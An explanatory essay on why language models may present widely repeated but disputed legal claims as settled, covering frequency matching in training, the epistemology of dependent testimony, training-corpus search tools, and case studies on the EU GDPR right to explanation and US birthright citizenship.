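# How AI models should handle legal and policy claims that are widely repeated but disputed

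## What repetition can and cannot show about a legal claim

Large language models learn mostly from web text and books, where some legal claims appear far more often than the sources that could confirm or correct them. Examples are the claims that directors of US companies must maximise profit and that a 1971 United Nations resolution settled the status of Taiwan. Journalists, bloggers and sometimes judges repeat such claims as settled law, although courts or scholars dispute them. A model trained on text that repeats a claim thousands of times may present it as settled too.

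A claim is disputed when competent authorities or qualified scholars disagree about it for stated reasons. Such a claim may still be true, so a model should not distrust it just because it is popular. How much repetition should count depends on where the repeated statements came from and whether any of their sources has the power to settle the question.

### How a share of the text becomes a share of the answers

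A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a passage. During training, software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model would give that token a higher probability. The software repeats this over trillions of tokens without checking whether the passages are correct.

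The simplest model of this kind only counts. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, estimate the probability of a word $w$ after a context $c$ as

$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{\text{cnt}(c\,w)}{\text{cnt}(c)}$$

where cnt is the number of times a string occurs in the training text and $c$ is the longest run of preceding words that occurs there at all. Suppose 100 documents discuss whether a traffic statute covers electric scooters. Eighty assert that it does, 20 deny it, and the wording is identical up to the deciding word. The formula gives "covers" a probability of 0.8.

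A neural network stores no such table of counts, but its training pushes it towards the same number. The penalty for each document is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that followed. If the model gives "covers" a probability of $q$, its average penalty over the 100 documents is

$$-0.8 \ln q - 0.2 \ln (1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.8$, where it comes to about 0.50. A model that went nearly all the way with the majority, at $q = 0.99$, would have a penalty of 0.93, because the 20 dissenting documents would then cost it so much. The sum comes out the same whether the highest court has adopted the majority reading or rejected it.

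A model that reproduces the proportions of its training text in this way is matching frequencies. If its answers follow its probabilities, 80 of every 100 people who ask about scooters will hear that the statute covers scooters, and 20 will hear that it does not. If the developer sets the model to always choose the most probable word, all 100 will hear the majority reading, so a claim's share of the answers can exceed its share of the text. Real models learn more than proportions, and how much that helps them is an empirical question. However, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found that small models gave a consistent false rule of arithmetic or algebra about as much probability as the correct one when both were equally common.

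A well-calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a form of calibration from the training penalty. If scaling the model's confident probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty, training can still improve the model. But the penalty measures how well the model predicts text. The model's 0.8 for the majority reading of the scooter statute is an excellent forecast of what the next document will assert, but it doesn't show whether that reading is correct.

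After this first training, developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Many then use reinforcement learning, which makes answers that score well with a grader more likely. Either step can teach a model to prefer statutes to blogs, or to admit that a question is open. Either can also disturb calibration, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates this risk by reprinting OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. A search system fetches documents when the question arrives and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. Those documents might include the statute, but they might also be ten blog posts, in which case the problem of counting repetitions returns on a smaller scale.

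### When repetition is evidence

Repetition can be very good evidence for a claim when the sources reached it independently. Suppose a reader thinks a yes-or-no claim is 50% likely to be true, and then a source that answers such questions correctly 60% of the time asserts it. The source is 1.5 times as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false (0.6 divided by 0.4), so the reader's estimate rises to 60%. If ten such sources each work out the answer for themselves and all agree, the reader multiplies 1.5 by itself ten times and gets odds of about 58 to 1, or 98%. But if nine of the ten copied the first, and would have done so whether it was right or wrong, their agreement adds no evidence and the estimate stays at 60%.

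The philosopher Alvin Goldman put this in general form. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between experts who contradict each other, and whether it helps to count how many stand on each side. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that someone hears from four people who all had it from the same place. Write $X$ for the event that the first source asserts a claim $H$, and $Y$ for the event that a second source asserts it too. The weight of their joint testimony is

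$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

For a blind follower, the last fraction is 1/1, so the follower's agreement adds no weight. Goldman points out that someone who repeats the guru only 40% of the time also adds nothing, provided the rate is the same for the guru's true and false beliefs. He calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A second source adds weight only if it is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. It may have reached the claim independently, as a second eyewitness does, or checked the first source's reasons for faults. An appeal court that reads the statute afresh before agreeing with the lower court has made such a check, unlike a law firm's newsletter that paraphrases the court's press summary.

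A small group of documents can therefore be stronger evidence than a large one. Suppose the 80 documents on scooters all rely on a single news report, while the 20 rely on five lawyers who each read the statute, and suppose the report and each lawyer are 60% reliable. With five independent sources against one, the odds are about 5 to 1 against the majority reading, so a careful reader would give that reading about a one in six chance of being correct, while the frequency-matching model asserts it four times in five.

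Several philosophers think Goldman overstated his case. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting how many people hold a view is often a bad idea, but he thinks dependent opinions can add something. Alves and Posselt's survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, retells Coady's example of people who trust a weather forecaster because they know the forecaster's record. Such people may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting.

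An example with invented numbers shows how much this concedes. A listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or a guesser (right 50% of the time). The forecast alone justifies 70% confidence. If a neighbour who follows good forecasters 80% of the time and guessers 20% of the time repeats it, confidence rises to 82%. Coady is right that the neighbour's repetition adds support. Yet Goldman's formula still holds because, given what the listener knows, the neighbour is more likely to repeat a true forecast (59%) than a false one (30%). Confidence cannot pass 90%, however many such neighbours repeat the forecast, because they supply information only about the forecaster, not the weather.

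In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett answers a related objection that the philosopher Jennifer Lackey raised in 2013. His opening case is a logic exam in which Anna gives one answer, Beth gives another, and Chad copies Beth. Lackey held that Chad's answer does count if he checked Beth's work, or at least satisfied himself that she was good at logic. If he copied blindly, his irrationality already explains why his answer is worthless, and no special rule about dependence is needed. Barnett replies with a case in which nobody is irrational. One person sexes chickens by their head movements, and millions of people do it by their strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. The lone expert judges a particular chicken female, and the millions judge it male. The chicken is equally likely to be either, because the millions have in effect run one test. By Barnett's criterion,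 a second opinion adds nothing if an observer could have predicted it with certainty from the first. That criterion suits legal texts well, since a hundred judges who apply the same rule of interpretation to the same sentence may agree because of the rule.

Independence alone does not make agreement reliable either. The calculation with ten sources worked because each was right more often than not. If ten independent sources were each right only 40% of the time, their agreement would lower the reader's confidence in the claim to about 2%. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024) identifies a gap in the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is more likely to be correct. Dellsén assumes that a dependent group and an independent group are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. Because dependent groups agree more often overall,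 this assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false claims. If the groups are instead assumed to be equally likely to agree on false claims, the conclusion reverses. Wright still values independence because people who think for themselves raise more objections, so an error has to survive more of them. On that view, one contested appeal, with briefs on both sides and a dissent, supports a reading of a statute more than a thousand summaries of the outcome do.

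### Legal authority and what counts as correct

Goldman's experts are witnesses to facts that exist without them. Some legal sources are more than witnesses, because they make the law that others describe. In the United States the ranking runs roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution, which overrides any statute that conflicts with it.
2. Statutes, which override rules that judges have developed on their own.
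3. Holdings, the parts of court decisions that resolve the case and bind lower courts.
4. Dicta, remarks in a judgment that the court did not need in order to decide the case. They may persuade later judges but do not bind them.
5. Commentary, from treatises and law review articles down to news reports and blogs.

On the list, only holdings and the sources above them are legal authority, meaning that they make or officially state the law. Their order is less tidy than the list suggests. A holding about what a statute means ranks below the statute because the legislature can displace the holding by changing the wording. Until it does, lower courts must follow the holding even if they would have read the text differently. A holding also binds only within the deciding court's reach. A Texas court deciding a question of Texas law may disregard the California Supreme Court's holding on a similar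 California rule, but if California law governs the case, the Texas court follows the California reading. Other legal systems have different rules, and international law has no court above all countries.

The number of documents need not follow this ranking. A legislature enacts a provision once, but commentary on it can run to thousands of pages. Courts also copy one another by design. When fifty trial judges apply a Supreme Court holding, they are close to being Goldman's reflectors. Their agreement is excellent evidence that the holding is in force, which is usually what the person asking wants to know, but poor evidence that the Supreme Court reasoned well.

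A correct answer to a settled question states the rule that the highest relevant authority has laid down for the right place and date, whether or not the rule is wise. An open question has no such rule yet, so a correct answer says that it is open and explains who holds which view and why. Frequency matching fails badly on open questions. If 100 people ask the scooter model about one, 80 get a flat assertion, 20 get a flat denial, and none learns that the law is unsettled. The opposite failure is false balance, presenting two positions as equally supported when they are not. If most courts have gone one way, an answer can say so while still reporting the dispute.

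Widely repeated claims fall into five kinds, and each calls for a different answer.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a correct answer does |
|---|---|---|
| False | US undercover police must admit who they are if someone asks | Denies it |
| Disputed | A statute has one of two possible meanings, and no court with the power to choose has done so | Gives both readings, the reasons for each and the balance of support |
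| Outdated | US courts must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute (the rule from 1984 until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024) | Gives the present rule and the date of the change |
| True only in some places | An injured person who was even slightly at fault recovers nothing (the general rule in Maryland and a few other US jurisdictions) | Names the place and the rule that applies there |
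| Settled but criticised | The US Constitution lets a city take a home, with compensation, for private redevelopment (a Supreme Court holding of 2005) | States it as law and reports the criticism as criticism |

Repetition misleads differently in each row. Textbooks taught deference to agencies for forty years, and there has been little time since the law changed in 2024 for newer writing to match that volume. Most American writing on accidents describes the majority rule, the one most jurisdictions follow, under which a careless victim receives reduced damages. That writing is accurate, but a careless Maryland cyclist who relied on it could recover nothing, because Maryland keeps a minority rule. When a holding is criticised, attacks on it may outnumber plain statements of it, and a model may then present the critics' view as the law.

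A legal claim can also be both disputed and settled. If one federal appeals court rules that a statute covers scooters and another rules that it doesn't, the claim is disputed nationally but settled within each court's region. A model that tells someone in one of those regions only that the claim is disputed gives a true answer but leaves out the useful part, which is how the court for their region ruled.

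### Counting a claim in the training text

Researchers can measure corpus frequency, the number of times a claim appears in a model's training text, only when developers publish that text. Most large companies do not, but the published collections are big enough to be informative. The infini-gram search engine covers four of them, with about 5 trillion tokens in all.

The engine lists every position in the corpus and sorts the list alphabetically by the words that begin at each position. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other, so the engine can count them by finding the first and last and subtracting their places in the list. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase.

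*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's training data for text matching an answer the model has just written. It covers the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data are public and, for the largest model, contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. In about 4.5 seconds, the tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in those documents, keeps the ones made of rarer words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each, ranked by relevance. Because it retrieves at most ten, it shows examples but does not measure how common a claim is. Liu and colleagues also warn against reading the matched documents as the cause of the answer or as support for it.

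Both tools match exact strings, so they miss other wordings of the same legal claim. A search for "directors must maximise profit" does not find "a board's only duty is to make money for its shareholders". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar failure in computer code.

In that study, renaming the variables in a program broke up the exact matches that OLMoTrace relies on. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how near the top the true source ranked. Paraphrasing ordinary prose changes more than names, so the loss there is probably at least as large.

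Exact search also counts text that rejects the claim, such as "It is a myth that directors must maximise profit" or a judgment that quotes the losing side's argument before rejecting it. Looser searches, for pages that contain both "directors" and "profit", find more paraphrases but also a great many unrelated pages.

A better count requires sorting documents by whether they support or oppose a claim, as a study of medical claims shows. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched three open corpora for documents containing both key terms from each of 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, such as a link between vaccines and autism. For each claim, they kept up to 100 documents in which the terms appeared within 200 characters of each other, and used GPT-4o to classify each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither. The support ratio is the number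 of supporting documents divided by the number that either supported or opposed the claim.

In the corpus called Dolma, an estimated 46,000 documents supported the link between vaccines and autism, but they made up only 31% of the documents that took a side. Only about 330 supported magnet therapy for arthritis, but they made up 66%. None of the three models with open training data denied the claim about magnets, or the claim that fluoride in water causes cancer, for which the share was 61%. Across the claims, this share tracked the answers of two of the models better than the raw count did. The evidence is thin because it covers only twelve claims and a few small models, but it fits the scooter example, where the answer depended on the share of documents on each side and not on the total.

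Jia and colleagues also found that most of the supporting documents came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few were peer-reviewed research. A strikingly large number were duplicates, and they suggest that counting only unique documents might predict model behaviour better. A legal version of the study would need to remove the duplicates, separate documents that endorse the claim from those that rebut it, and sort the remaining material into statutes, holdings, dicta and commentary.

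## The right to explanation in EU data protection law

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Within months of its adoption, researchers, journalists and public bodies were writing that it gave people a right to an explanation when software made a decision about them, such as turning down a loan. Legal scholars disputed this for years. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that the right exists, though it covers fewer decisions than many early reports had claimed.

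### How the claim spread

The claim came in large part from a short paper of June 2016, in which the Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman told a technical audience that the new law would "effectively create a 'right to explanation'" of algorithmic decisions. The news site Fusion covered the supposed right on 5 July, and *Wired* followed on 11 July. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) lists other sources that made the claim, including the UK's data protection regulator, a House of Commons committee, a European Parliament briefing and *Forbes*.

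If these writers relied on the Oxford paper and did not read the law themselves, their agreement added little evidence, for the reasons Goldman gave. The paper's legal argument also changed between versions. Selbst and Powles point out in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that Goodman and Flaxman first derived the right from Recital 71, a passage in the GDPR's preamble, but later dropped that argument and relied on Articles 13 and 14 instead. Anyone who took the claim from the first version was repeating a conclusion that Goodman and Flaxman later defended on different grounds.

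The dispute turns on four parts of the GDPR.

| Provision | What it requires of the company | When |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | To tell people that it uses automated decision-making and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" | When it collects the data, or soon after it obtains them from someone else |
| Article 15(1)(h) | To give the same information to anyone who asks for it | At any time |
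| Article 22(3) | To let people obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision | After the decision |
| Recital 71 (not binding) | The same safeguards as Article 22(3), plus "an explanation of the decision reached" | After the decision |

### The 2017 rebuttal

Wachter and colleagues distinguish explaining a system from explaining an individual decision. Suppose a lender's software starts every applicant at 500 points, adds 10 for each year at the current address, subtracts 40 for each missed payment and accepts anyone with at least 560. Describing those rules explains the system. Telling a rejected applicant that she scored 540 because of eight years at her address and one missed payment explains the decision. The lender can describe its rules at any time, but it can explain her score only after the software has produced it. Wachter and colleagues took the popular claim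 of a right to explanation to be about individual decisions, and argued that the GDPR guarantees only general information about the system.

They looked for a duty to explain individual decisions in Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The article permits such decisions in some cases, for example where a contract requires them or the person consents, and its third paragraph then guarantees the safeguards in the table, which do not include an explanation.

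Recital 71 does mention a right to an explanation, but a recital only sets out the background and purpose of a law. The EU Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital may help interpret a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". The drafting history also counted against the right. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed adding a right to an explanation of the decision to the binding article, but the final law mentions it only in the recital. Wachter and colleagues inferred that the legislators had left it out of the article on purpose.

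Articles 13 and 14 failed for a different reason. They normally apply when a company collects someone's data, before it makes any decision. At that point the lender can describe its scoring rules, but it can't explain the applicant's score because it hasn't calculated one yet.

Article 15 was harder to dismiss, because a person can invoke it after a refusal. Wachter and colleagues replied that the article also covers the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which refers to the future and fits badly with a decision already made. They added that most member states had read a similar right in the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, as covering only how the system works. But they admitted that the wording of Article 15 could not settle the matter by itself, and that a court might one day read a right to explanation into Article 22(3), which requires "suitable measures" to protect people.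 Their conclusion was therefore more guarded than their title. They described the right that the GDPR did provide as a "right to be informed".

### The case for the right

Selbst and Powles objected that meaningful information about a system's logic is already an explanation. Wachter and colleagues had themselves described the right to be informed as a limited right to explanation of how a system works. Selbst and Powles feared that defendants would cite the title of Wachter and colleagues' paper to escape even the duty to provide that information. A language model trained on text that cites the title far more often than the argument could wrongly deny that this duty exists.

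They also disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Most machine-learning models always give the same output for the same input, so a complete account of the system, together with a person's data, explains that person's result. Anyone who knows the lender's rules and the applicant's record can work out the 540. The distinction matters only when the company gives a partial account, such as saying that it considers address history and missed payments.

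The two sides disagreed over how much detail "meaningful" information must include, though neither thought the GDPR required a complete account. Selbst and Powles proposed a practical test of whether the information is good enough for people to use their other rights, such as contesting the decision or recognising unlawful discrimination. A loan applicant who knows only that the lender looks at missed payments cannot tell whether a mistaken entry led to her rejection. Their reading seems stronger, because a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. But in 2017 no court with the power to settle the question had adopted it.

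Malgieri and Comandé (2017), in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, also defended a right to explanation, which they called a right to "legibility". They were concerned that the people affected by an algorithm often cannot understand it even when they know it exists, and that with machine learning the company itself may not understand it either. They therefore read the GDPR as giving people a right to information that they can make sense of.

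Europe's data protection authorities leaned toward the same view. In the final version of their joint guidelines, from February 2018, they advised companies to find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it. But guidelines do not bind courts, so the question was still open when the GDPR began to apply three months later.

### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

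The case that ended the dispute began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. It refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had assessed her, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

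In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not told CK enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, thought the agency had done its duty, so CK went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who advised that she needed the agency's formula and the values it had assigned to her. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the advisory opinion that preceded the judgment, Richard de la Tour (2024) recounts that the expert also wanted the agency to produce at least 25 comparable profiles of other people so that someone could check the result.

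The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the GDPR required. While the case was pending, the CJEU ruled in another case, *SCHUFA*, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to offer a contract. Article 22 can therefore apply to a credit agency even when its client makes the final decision.

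In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU found in Article 15(1)(h) "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The judges reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision unless they understand why it went against them. They cited Recital 71, but only to interpret Article 15, which is binding. Wachter and colleagues were therefore right that the recital creates no right by itself, but wrong that Article 15 covers only the system's general workings. The judges' reasoning is much closer to Selbst and Powles's. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so the right does not depend on a passing remark.

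The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let people see which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that a court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different data would have changed the result. For example, the lender could tell the applicant with 540 points that she would have got the loan with no missed payment, or after two more years at her address. Companies cannot refuse on the grounds that their systems are too complicated to explain. If the Vienna court confirms that the result Dun & Bradstreet gave CK differed from the profile that led to the refusal, the company must also explain why.

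Trade secrets can limit the explanation a person receives, but the company does not decide by how much. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much to disclose. Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that national law may not decide the result of this weighing in advance.

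The CJEU left CK's case for the Vienna court to decide. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that its interpretation also binds other national courts facing a similar issue.

### What the ruling leaves open

Some academic writing remains cautious, such as Loredan's *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (2026), which calls the judgment an "unexpected resolution" that "arguably confirmed" the right. Radtke's *Right to explanation* is firmer, saying the ruling ends the discussion "for the time being", and this fits the text of the judgment better. The existence of the right is settled, and the remaining doubts are about how useful it is in practice.

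In *A Procedural Sedative* (2025), the Amsterdam researcher Ljubiša Metikoš argues that people now have a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. Companies choose what to tell people and have an interest in reassuring them. Different methods of interpreting the same complex model can also produce contradictory explanations. Because the ruling excludes technical detail, outsiders may be unable to check any of these explanations.

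This reading of the judgment goes a little too far, because a company that must explain the principles it "actually applied" breaks the law if it describes different ones. But the practical objection is still valid, since CK discovered the contradiction only because the agency's account so obviously conflicted with the refusal. Metikoš adds that data protection authorities are already overloaded, so a company that claims a trade secret may gain a long delay even if it loses.

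Companies, for their part, complain that the judges gave little detail on how to describe "procedure and principles". Lawyers at Covington make this point on the firm's blog, Inside Privacy. Three of them represented Dun & Bradstreet in the case, but their point is correct. Radtke also lists the right to contest a decision as an open question, because the CJEU has not defined what it requires.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

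The EU has since enacted a second right to explanation. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask whoever uses certain high-risk AI systems for an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used for credit scoring and recruitment, except those used for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

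Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it covers fewer cases after the 2025 ruling. Radtke thinks it will mainly add information about the AI system's role in the decision. Its wording also suggests that it could help when a person decides using an AI system's output, because it is not limited to decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR is.

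The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment kept the general date but moved the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The amended text, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so Article 86 has applied since the general date.

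However, the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk was among those postponed. A company could argue that no system is "high-risk" for the purposes of Article 86 until December 2027. A person seeking an explanation could reply that the list already exists and that legislators would have postponed Article 86 itself if they had wanted to. The amended text doesn't settle which reading is correct. An assistant that gives either date alone would mislead people about whether they can use the right today.

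### The answer in 2018 and the answer now

The claim, popular in 2016, that EU data protection law gives people a right to explanation turned out to be largely right. Its broadest version was wrong, since the right does not cover every decision an algorithm makes, and Recital 71 alone could not have supported it. But a model that distrusted the claim because it was popular, or because a prominent article had rebutted it, would have been less accurate about the law than the journalists who repeated the claim.

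That does not make a flat "yes" the best answer in 2018. The CJEU's interpretation describes what Article 15 has meant since it began to apply, so CK had the right all along, but nobody could have been sure of that before the judgment. A good assistant asked in June 2018 whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision could have written:

> You may be entitled to an explanation. If software alone made a decision that significantly affects you, the GDPR entitles you to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagree about whether this includes the reasons for your particular decision. The only passage that expressly provides for such an explanation is not binding, but data protection authorities advise companies to tell you the rationale or criteria. The EU Court of Justice has not yet ruled. You can ask the company for an explanation,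 and complain to your data protection authority if it refuses.

In December 2026 the answer should be:

> Yes, you have a right to an explanation if software alone made the decision and the decision significantly affects you. A credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relied heavily on it. The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22) that the company must explain in plain terms how it used your data to reach the result, but it doesn't normally have to disclose its full algorithm. If the company claims a trade secret, an authority or court decides how much you see. If a person made the decision with the help of AI, Article 86 of the AI Act may also entitle you to an explanation. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but it is unclear whether you can rely on it before December 2027.

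The answer changes from "possibly" to "yes" because a court with the power to choose between the readings has done so. It leaves out the scholars' disagreement for the same reason, since presenting them today as two equal camps would be false balance. It also omits the non-binding recital, because the right now rests on Article 15 as the CJEU has interpreted it. The sentence on credit scores comes from *SCHUFA*, and those on algorithms and trade secrets come from the 2025 judgment. The answer adds Article 86 because the AI Act did not exist in 2018. The uncertainty is now about that newer provision, and the condition that software alone made the decision still applies.

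A model will not necessarily make this change by itself. If its training text ends in 2024, that text contains eight years of argument about an open question and no judgment. A newer model's training text may still include far more from before the ruling than after it, as with the old US rule on deference to agencies. An assistant can reduce the risk of giving an outdated answer by searching for later rulings before it calls a legal question open, and by giving the date of the authority it relies on.

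The 2026 answer may also become outdated. The digital rights group EDRi warned in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (June 2026) that the changes to the AI Act set a precedent for a separate "Data Omnibus" and other attempts to reopen EU digital law. Any change to Article 15 of the GDPR would be a reason to check the answer again.

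## Birthright citizenship in the United States

Almost everyone born in the United States is a US citizen from birth, regardless of their parents' citizenship. For most of the past century, officials, judges and scholars repeated this rule with little dissent. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of some children born to foreign parents, and several law professors published historical arguments that fully or partly supported his position. The Supreme Court ruled against the order on 30 June 2026.

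As with the EU right to explanation, a court confirmed the popular claim, but here only a small minority of scholars had challenged it. Four of the nine justices accepted at least part of their argument, so the case is a good test of how prominently a model should mention a minority view.

### The Citizenship Clause and *Wong Kim Ark*

In 1857 the Supreme Court held in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* that Black people descended from slaves could not be US citizens. After the Civil War, the Fourteenth Amendment (1868) reversed that decision. Its first sentence, the Citizenship Clause, grants citizenship to people "born or naturalized in the United States, and subject to the jurisdiction thereof".

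The dispute is about whether children born in the United States are also subject to its jurisdiction. On the broad reading, people are subject to US jurisdiction if the US government has authority over them, as it does over nearly everyone on its territory. The traditional exceptions are the children of foreign diplomats, foreign rulers and enemy forces occupying US territory, and children born on foreign government ships. Members of Native American tribes were also an exception, because the United States dealt with the tribes as separate nations, but Congress made them citizens in 1924.

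The leading case concerned Wong Kim Ark, who was born in San Francisco in the early 1870s to Chinese parents. In 1895 officials refused to let him back into the country after a visit to China, arguing that he was a subject of the Chinese emperor, like his parents. In 1898 the Supreme Court ruled for him 6–2. It reasoned that the Clause had adopted the English common law rule, under which birth in the country was enough.

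Wong's parents had entered lawfully and had their permanent home, or domicile, in the United States. The Court could have decided his case without considering the children of tourists or of people in the country illegally. Its reasoning covered those children too, but lawyers disagreed about whether that reasoning was part of the holding or only dicta.

### How the consensus formed

The Supreme Court later treated the broad reading as obvious. In 1957 it described a child whose parents were in the country illegally as "of course" a citizen, and it made a similar remark in 1985. *Testimony of Amanda Frost* (Frost, 2026) cites both remarks, along with State Department instructions to recognise such children as citizens. But both cases were about deporting the parents, and neither outcome depended on whether the child was a citizen. The remarks show what the justices assumed, but they are weak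 evidence that anyone had re-examined the question.

The same is true of much repetition outside the courts. A passport official who follows the State Department manual is, like Goldman's reflectors, repeating a source without independently assessing it, so even millions of passports add little evidence about what the Clause meant in 1868.

The practice was also less continuous than recent writing suggests. In the mid-1880s the State Department began denying citizenship to some children of temporary visitors, and several writers on international law supported this. Menashi (2026), in *The Birthright Citizenship Debate*, adds that two federal appeals courts acknowledged early twentieth-century regulations and a 1953 treatise that favoured the narrow view, although both courts ruled against Trump's order. A model trained mostly on recent writing would have little of this older material in its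 training data.

By the time of the order, even opponents of the government's broad reading of the Citizenship Clause recognised that most scholars supported it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Citizenship Clause's Original Meaning and What It Means Today* argues for a narrow reading but refers to the "prevailing academic consensus" behind the broad one.

### Several narrow readings

Most of the recent debate is among originalists, who interpret the Constitution by its meaning when it was adopted. In *Birthright Citizenship Re-Examined*, Ramsey (2026) defends the broad reading on originalist grounds and points out that his two main opponents, Kurt Lash and Ilan Wurman, disagree with each other. The table shows how each scholar would classify a child born in the United States to foreign parents.

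| Scholar | Parents in the country unlawfully | Parents visiting lawfully for a short time |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | Citizen | Citizen |
| Lash | Not a citizen | Citizen, though he finds the question close |
| Wurman | Not a citizen | Probably not a citizen |
| Samuel Estreicher and Rudra Reddy | Not a citizen | Doubtful |

In a paper announced in Legal History Blog's *Lee on Birthright Citizenship and Residence* (2026), Thomas Lee takes a middle position, under which a child's citizenship depends on whether the parents reside in the country. A count of supporters of "the narrow reading" therefore combines people who disagree about which children are citizens. For example, Lash would recognise a tourist's child as a citizen, but Wurman probably would not.

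### The arguments from history

Wurman (2026), in *Written Testimony of Ilan Wurman*, starts from the English rule that the Clause is supposed to have adopted and argues that birth on the king's soil was never sufficient under it. The parents also had to be under the king's protection, for which they owed him allegiance. Invading soldiers did not meet this condition, so their children did not qualify even if they were born in England. Foreign merchants met it because the king had let them in, first through letters of safe-conduct and later through statutes. On this account, someone who entered without permission had no such protection, and neither did their child.

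The best reply to the claim that parents needed permission to be in the country comes from the history of the Roma. English law ordered them to leave under threat of imprisonment or even death, yet their children born there were still the king's subjects. Chief Justice John Roberts used this example against the claim in *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), the Supreme Court's decision on Trump's order. In the US Senate in 1866, a critic asked whether a citizenship bill would make citizens of the children of Chinese and Roma parents, and its sponsor, Lyman Trumbull, answered "Undoubtedly".

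Trumbull's clearest statements about immigrants' children support the broad reading, although supporters of a narrow reading quote him too. During the debate on the Clause, he asked what "subject to the jurisdiction" meant and answered, "Not owing allegiance to anybody else." This seems to exclude a foreign visitor's child, because the visitor owes allegiance to another country. But Trumbull was discussing Native American tribes, and he had also told the Senate that a foreigner's infant child born in the country was a citizen under the earlier bill.

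The strongest argument for the narrow reading is based on the status of the tribes. Trumbull conceded that the United States had the power to impose its laws on them, but said that doing so would violate its treaties. Menashi infers that jurisdiction depended on whether the government would actually exercise its full authority over people or treat them as members of a separate political community. If so, the government's power to apply US law to a visitor's child might not be enough to make the child a citizen.

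Roberts answered that the United States had given up part of its territorial jurisdiction to the tribes, as it does for foreign diplomats, but had made no such concession to private visitors. He relied on *The Schooner Exchange*, an 1812 case about a French warship in Philadelphia. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the ship was exempt from US jurisdiction because it belonged to a foreign ruler, but that private foreigners who came for "business or caprice" were not. The phrase "subject to the jurisdiction" had this established legal meaning when Congress used it. This meaning explains the exceptions better than a test of parental allegiance, which would also have excluded Wong Kim Ark.

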